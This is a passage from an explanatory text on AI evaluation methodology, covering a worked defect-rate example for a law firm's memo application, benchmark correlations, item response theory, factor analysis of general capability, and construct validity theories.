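The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if the upper 95% bound on the rate of defects after review is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. Reynolds's invented results, each out of 200 requests, are:

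| Type of request | Defects in drafts | Defects after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 | 1 | at most 2.35% | Accepted |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 | 18 | at least 5.90% | Rejected |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | at least 8.41% | Rejected |

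The upper bounds come from the same reasoning as the bound for a perfect score. If the true defect rate were 2.35%, the firm would see one defect or none in 200 requests only 5% of the time. The firm can therefore meet the 3% limit with one defect but not with two. The second row shows only that 200 requests were too few to establish that the application is safe enough, not that it is unsafe.

The limit is hard to meet with this sample size, since an application that left defects in 1% of its memos would pass only about 40% of the time. Eight more requests without a defect would have brought the bound in the second row just under 3%. But if the firm kept adding requests until the bound fell below the limit, it would accept bad applications more often than the 95% level implies. The firm also can't combine the first two rows to narrow the interval for the second, because the rows describe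 different conditions.

Success with termination clauses does not carry over to notice periods, although both are employment law and the same application wrote the memos. The lawyers' review was also less effective on notice periods, removing 37 of the 38 defects in the first row but only 34 of the 52 in the third. If the firm had measured the review only on termination clauses and assumed the same success rate for notice periods, it would have expected one or two defective memos to remain, when 18 did.

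The study also doesn't show whether the benchmark score predicts the quality of the memos. The firm tested only one application, and its score is the same for every request, so the score cannot explain why some memos were defective. To find out whether higher scores go with fewer defects, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests. It doesn't need to do this for its own decision, because it has now measured the use it cares about.

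Direct testing is expensive. This study needs 800 draft memos, a lawyer's review of each one, and separate scorers before and after the review. Reynolds calls the design deliberately demanding and accepts lighter evidence for narrower claims. The bounds treat the memos as independent, but the same lawyers would review many of them. A real study should account for this dependence, as with task families.

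None of the four results covers a later build of the application. If the firm replaces the model or rebuilds the database index, the results from its 200 termination-clause requests will be about an application it no longer uses, even if the product keeps its name. Reynolds suggests either freezing the components or deciding in advance which changes will require a new test. The new build would also have to meet the 3% limit, and the firm would need new memos to show that it does.

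## When do many tests add up to evidence of a general capability?

The law firm could test the one use it cared about, but a claim of general capability covers more tasks than anyone will ever test. People who make such a claim usually cite good results on many different benchmarks. If a model does well at law, mathematics, programming and reading diagrams, one broad ability can seem a simpler explanation than four separate ones.

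Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

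The individual correlations are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98. The median over all pairs is less noisy, though the pairs aren't independent, because many of them share the same models.

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists have therefore long had a definition of general intelligence, based on how abilities correlate and not on how many there are. AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this definition.

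### A common scale for ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which can link two versions of a case set, can also summarise results on many tests. In a common form, the chance that a system passes a case is

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the case's difficulty, on the same scale. The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability goes from below the difficulty to above it. A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time.

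Suppose the team's system has an ability of 2.4, and a case has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The system passes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.4)), or 92%. On a case with the same discrimination but a difficulty of 3.4, the probability falls to 27%. If that harder case had a discrimination of 2, the probability would be 12%.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best explain the whole table of passes and failures. When two systems have attempted the same cases, the one with the larger sum of discriminations (a) over the cases it passed gets the higher estimated ability. A pass on a case with a discrimination of 2 therefore counts twice as much as a pass on one with a discrimination of 1, and two systems that both pass 92 cases can get different estimates.

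The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the formula to whole benchmarks, with the expected score in place of the chance of passing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. By June 2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These units are arbitrary, so GPT-5's score being about 15% higher does not mean it is 15% more capable.

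Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Putting index scores into the formula gives these expected results:

| Index score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is near its difficulty, but it can hardly distinguish Claude Fable 5.1, at 164, from GPT-6 Astra, at 166. To keep ranking the best models, an index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

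### How much one factor explains

The index assumes that one quantity is enough. *Factor analysis* is a way to examine that assumption. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the columns rise and fall together, a few hidden quantities, called factors, may account for most of the differences between rows. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first sum's share of the variance shows how well a single number summarises the table.

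That share depends partly on how many benchmarks there are. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

An average correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a share of 60% with five benchmarks and 52% with 30. Even four unrelated benchmarks give 25%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half the variance in the data behind the index. All its weights were positive and most were similar in size, so it was close to a plain average of the scores. Krakauer used five older and more similar benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond) and found that the first component captured a much larger share of the variance for the 19 models with complete scores. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac.

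| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the first factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores. The figure for AI models is somewhat inflated by comparison, because models differ from one another far more than people do. A sample that includes both weak early models and the best recent ones will show strong correlations on almost any set of tests.

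Hardy and colleagues also found a strong general factor among the 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*. Their preferred account of the scores gives each model one general ability and a separate ability for each of six benchmarks. About 43% of the variance in scores came from some benchmarks being harder than others, and about 40% was linked to model size, but neither percentage is the general factor's share.

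Ranking models by this general factor instead of their leaderboard average left the overall order much the same, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model in the top 1% stayed there. So a general factor can exist and still be a poor basis for choosing between the top models.

### Why do the scores rise together?

Later models tend to be larger and trained on more data with better methods, so their scores could rise on every benchmark even if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing the trend with release date from each benchmark and analysing what remained. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

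Controlling for release date still leaves differences in size or budget between models released in the same month. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the general factor rose steeply and consistently with the number of parameters, while most of the benchmark-specific abilities hardly changed. Someone who believes in a general ability can reply that, if larger models are better at everything, size is a cause of that ability rather than an alternative explanation for the results.

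A buyer can use the correlation between benchmark scores to guess a model's rank on an unfamiliar benchmark, whatever causes the correlation. But the correlation does not show that the model uses a single ability for all the tasks. Larger towns tend to have both more dentists and more restaurants, but opening a restaurant does not bring in a dentist. Similarly, a factor that distinguishes models from one another need not correspond to anything inside a single model.

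Krakauer calls the statistical pattern "psychometric g" and its supposed cause "psychological g". Psychologists still disagree about psychological g. Some think test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, while others think they correlate because abilities help one another develop.

Epoch AI similarly distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability needs its own work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so benchmark scores look much the same as in the deep world.

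The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a high index score is good evidence that a model will handle them, but in the contingent world it is mainly evidence about the kinds of task on which developers pay to improve performance.

Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in its second component, which was borderline significant. Models that scored high on this component were good at operating computers and acting as agents, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

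After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer sees this as a stronger sign of specialisation, but most of it follows from the subtraction itself. The first component is nearly a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five numbers that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary by similar amounts, whatever the models are like. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond results were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval results (0.53), though both figures come from only 19 models.

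Changing one model's training is a more direct test of whether tests share a general capability than comparing many models. In the experiments with Olmo 3, training on MuSR puzzles did not help with another set of detective puzzles, while training on equivalents of MBPP exercises also helped with HumanEval. These mixed results don't fully fit either a single general capability or a set of entirely separate skills.

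### A factor is relative to its tests and models

Krakauer found that, on four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer interprets the drop as general ability splintering when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering.

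The later group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even in meaningless data. Another likely reason for the drop is that strong models all score near the top on tests such as GSM8K, which leaves little variation for a common factor to explain. In Krakauer's analysis of all 22 models with complete scores on the four benchmarks, the first component still explained 93% of the variance. Krakauer presents the results as preliminary and says there are too few models to confirm a second factor.

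The choice of tests matters as well. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. It attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the preconditions of factor analysis, one of which is a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may need a different one.

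Many models in Epoch AI's data lack scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. This may make the scores look more orderly than they would if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

Defenders of an index can accept all this and treat the index as a summary of its 41 benchmarks, but that summary doesn't guarantee how a system will perform on a benchmark that the index doesn't include.

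### Predicting tasks that nobody has run

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks. This is a weak test because the index was calculated from those same scores. A stricter test is to leave some results out, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual results.

A common measure of such predictions is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen case the model passed had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen case it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

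Hardy and colleagues withheld some of the models' answers and predicted them from the rest. A single general factor achieved an AUC of 0.90. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised it to 0.95, but so did using six separate abilities and no general factor. Predicting more answers on benchmarks already used to estimate the abilities therefore can't show that a general ability exists. Only predictions for a benchmark left entirely out of those estimates could show that.

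In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) made predictions of this kind for 41 models. They listed 35 mathematical abilities, including areas of knowledge such as algebra and skills such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it required, and experts checked a 10% sample. The researchers then estimated each model's 35 abilities from its results on one benchmark and predicted which questions it would get right on another.

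They used three mathematics benchmarks, which gave six such predictions. The AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 according to the abstract, but from 0.77 to 0.81 according to the results section. AUCs were somewhat higher, at 0.80 to 0.89, for predictions on new questions from the same benchmark. These AUCs are all well above the 0.5 that the researchers report for two simpler methods, one based on a model's overall accuracy and the other on a single ability.

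But those two methods could only have scored an AUC of 0.5. The researchers gave every unseen question the same neutral difficulty, so a method with only one number per model predicts that a given model is equally likely to pass each question. It therefore can't distinguish the questions the model will pass from those it will fail.

A fairer baseline would use the labels but ignore which model is answering. If questions that need calculus are hard for every model, the labels alone will predict many failures. The study shows that the labels carry over to new benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much each model's ability profile adds to the predictions. The cross-benchmark tests also covered only mathematics. For physics, chemistry and computer science, the researchers found AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79, but they used one benchmark and predicted questions within each subject.

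Zhou and others took a broader approach in "General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power", a 2025 preprint since published in *Nature*. Their method, ADeLe, rates how much of each ability a task demands and places models on the same scales. Microsoft, whose researchers led the work, says in *ADeLe* that this makes it possible to predict performance on new tasks and to link failures to particular weaknesses.

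Suppose a task demands strong reasoning but little knowledge, and a model has extensive knowledge but only moderate reasoning. A single index might rate the model above the task and predict a pass. Separate scales would predict a failure, because knowledge can't make up for the missing reasoning. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, describes a real puzzle of this sort, in which systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle to play Pokémon.

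Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* says that current benchmarks struggle to predict how models will perform on unfamiliar tasks. Accurate predictions are stronger evidence of a general ability when they are for a new benchmark in a new subject than when they are for new questions from a known benchmark. In either case, they should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that each model will do as well as others with a similar average score.

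### Different theories of the same score

Every method so far assumes something about what it means to be capable. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should state that assumption. Most benchmarks report an average, which treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory instead estimates a single hidden ability and gives some questions more weight than others. *Cognitive diagnostic models* replace that single ability with a checklist of skills.

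In one version of the checklist, a system usually passes a case if it has every skill the case needs, though it occasionally slips. If it lacks any of those skills, it passes only by an occasional lucky guess. In Jo and Wilson's example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction.

The choice of theory could change what the team concludes from its 92% pass rate. Suppose the instructions point to the faulty line in 93 of the 100 cases, so only seven require the system to find the fault itself. A system that can rewrite a line but cannot find faults, with a slip rate of 2% and a guess rate of 10%, would pass about 93 × 0.98 + 7 × 0.10, or 92 cases. A system with both skills and a slip rate of 8% would also pass about 92. If the team's programmers never know where the fault is, the first system will repair 10% of their programs and the second 92%.

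The theories also all assume that errors are random, which fits people better than AI systems. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's errors often depend systematically on wording, settings and context. They suggest adding terms for these effects to whichever theory the evaluator uses, and they do not claim that any theory is best for every purpose. Unlike the average, the checklist needs someone to list the right skills and label every case correctly.

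### An argument or a network

Psychologists call an ability such as reasoning a *construct*, and they say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Two traditions in human testing differ on what an evaluator must provide to show that a test does this.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treated validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts this approach to AI in four steps: state the conclusion, list the conditions that must hold for it to follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. The team may keep its conclusion about similar short programs but drop the one about a general ability to repair programs.

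In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a different account, in which a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of predicted relations between that construct, other constructs and observable results. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers who want to claim that language models can reason should draw up such a network before they build a benchmark. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning, and those abilities under a general factor.

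The network then implies several checks, which for program repair might look like this:

| Check | What the team would look for |
|---|---|
| Content | The cases represent the kinds of repair that the ability covers |
| Concurrent | An independently built repair test ranks systems in a similar order |
| Criterion | Higher scores go with more successful repairs at work |
| Convergent | Scores rise with related abilities, such as explaining what a program does |
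| Discriminant | Scores do not follow abilities that should be unrelated |

If a check fails, either the benchmark or the network may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because the design of AI benchmarks is less mature than the theory of human abilities. That is a reasonable starting point, but the theory describes people. Some studies suggest that language models combine strong reasoning with weak working memory, two abilities that are correlated in humans. An evaluator who always blamed the benchmark would miss any real difference between how abilities are organised in models and in people.

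Because benchmarks agree so strongly, the convergent check is too easy to pass and the discriminant check is very hard to pass. When rankings from different categories have a median correlation of 0.68, almost any new test will appear to agree with a reasoning test. Zhang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.66 between estimates of the same mathematical ability from different benchmarks, but a general factor alone could produce that. To show that algebra is a distinct ability, algebra scores from two benchmarks would have to correlate more strongly than algebra scores from one benchmark and geometry scores from the other.

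Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach leaves reasoning largely undefined, and so gives a benchmark's designer little guidance. He also rejects a third account, by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, in which the ability must exist inside the system and cause its scores. Researchers who study the insides of language models have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

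Reynolds replies that an evaluator can use Kane's approach without saying what reasoning is. The law firm could find out how many defective memos its application produces without deciding whether the application reasons. The firm also could not have learned from a well-supported claim about reasoning whether its lawyers catch the application's errors.

The two accounts are less opposed than this exchange suggests. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical abilities usually need a network to support them, and Freiesleben is also a co-author of *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which follows Kane. To claim a pass rate for a particular kind of work, a team needs Kane's argument. If it calls the result "reasoning", it also needs the network, because readers will take the word to mean what it means for people and expect the system to have all the abilities that usually come with it.

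Using an existing human test does not supply that network. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and others that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks.

### Why more domains are not enough

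Reynolds argues that adding more subjects to a test broadens what was tested but does not by itself justify a claim about anything else. As in Goodman's riddle about emeralds, the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Passing tasks in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is consistent with a general capability, but also with a system that does well when the task is short, the format is familiar, all the information is in the prompt, similar material was in the training data, and no user or tool intervenes.

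If the team added 19 more subjects but kept every case short and self-contained, good results would fit both hypotheses equally well. Fifty long cases that require the system to find missing information could distinguish between the hypotheses, even if all the cases came from one subject.

Combining the subjects into a total raises two further problems. A gain of five points in law may not represent the same improvement as a gain of five points in mathematics, even if both scores run from 0 to 100. An average also lets strength in one subject cancel weakness in another. That may be harmless in a description of the results, but a high mathematics score does not protect a client whose lawyer cites a case the system invented.

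Reynolds considers correlation across subjects better evidence than the number of subjects, because separate narrow skills need not improve together. The correlation still applies only to the systems and tests in the sample. To generalize beyond them, evaluators have to vary the conditions they suspect of limiting the result, or draw test cases from the work they want to make a claim about.

A benchmark supports a claim about finished work at a given kind of workplace if its scores predict success on realistic tasks across independently developed systems, success on those tasks predicts the quality of finished work at several such workplaces, and both relations hold in later months. To link these findings, each study has to use the same systems, tasks and measure of success as the one before it, or show that the differences do not matter. Two sound studies may both use the phrase "legal reasoning"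 and still have too little in common to be linked in this way.

Establishing the first of those links requires many systems, because each system provides only one pair of scores. With ten independent systems, an observed correlation of 0.7 between benchmark scores and success at work has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92. With 41 systems, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.83. Many models are modified copies of others, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Giving the same ten systems more tasks would reduce it very little.
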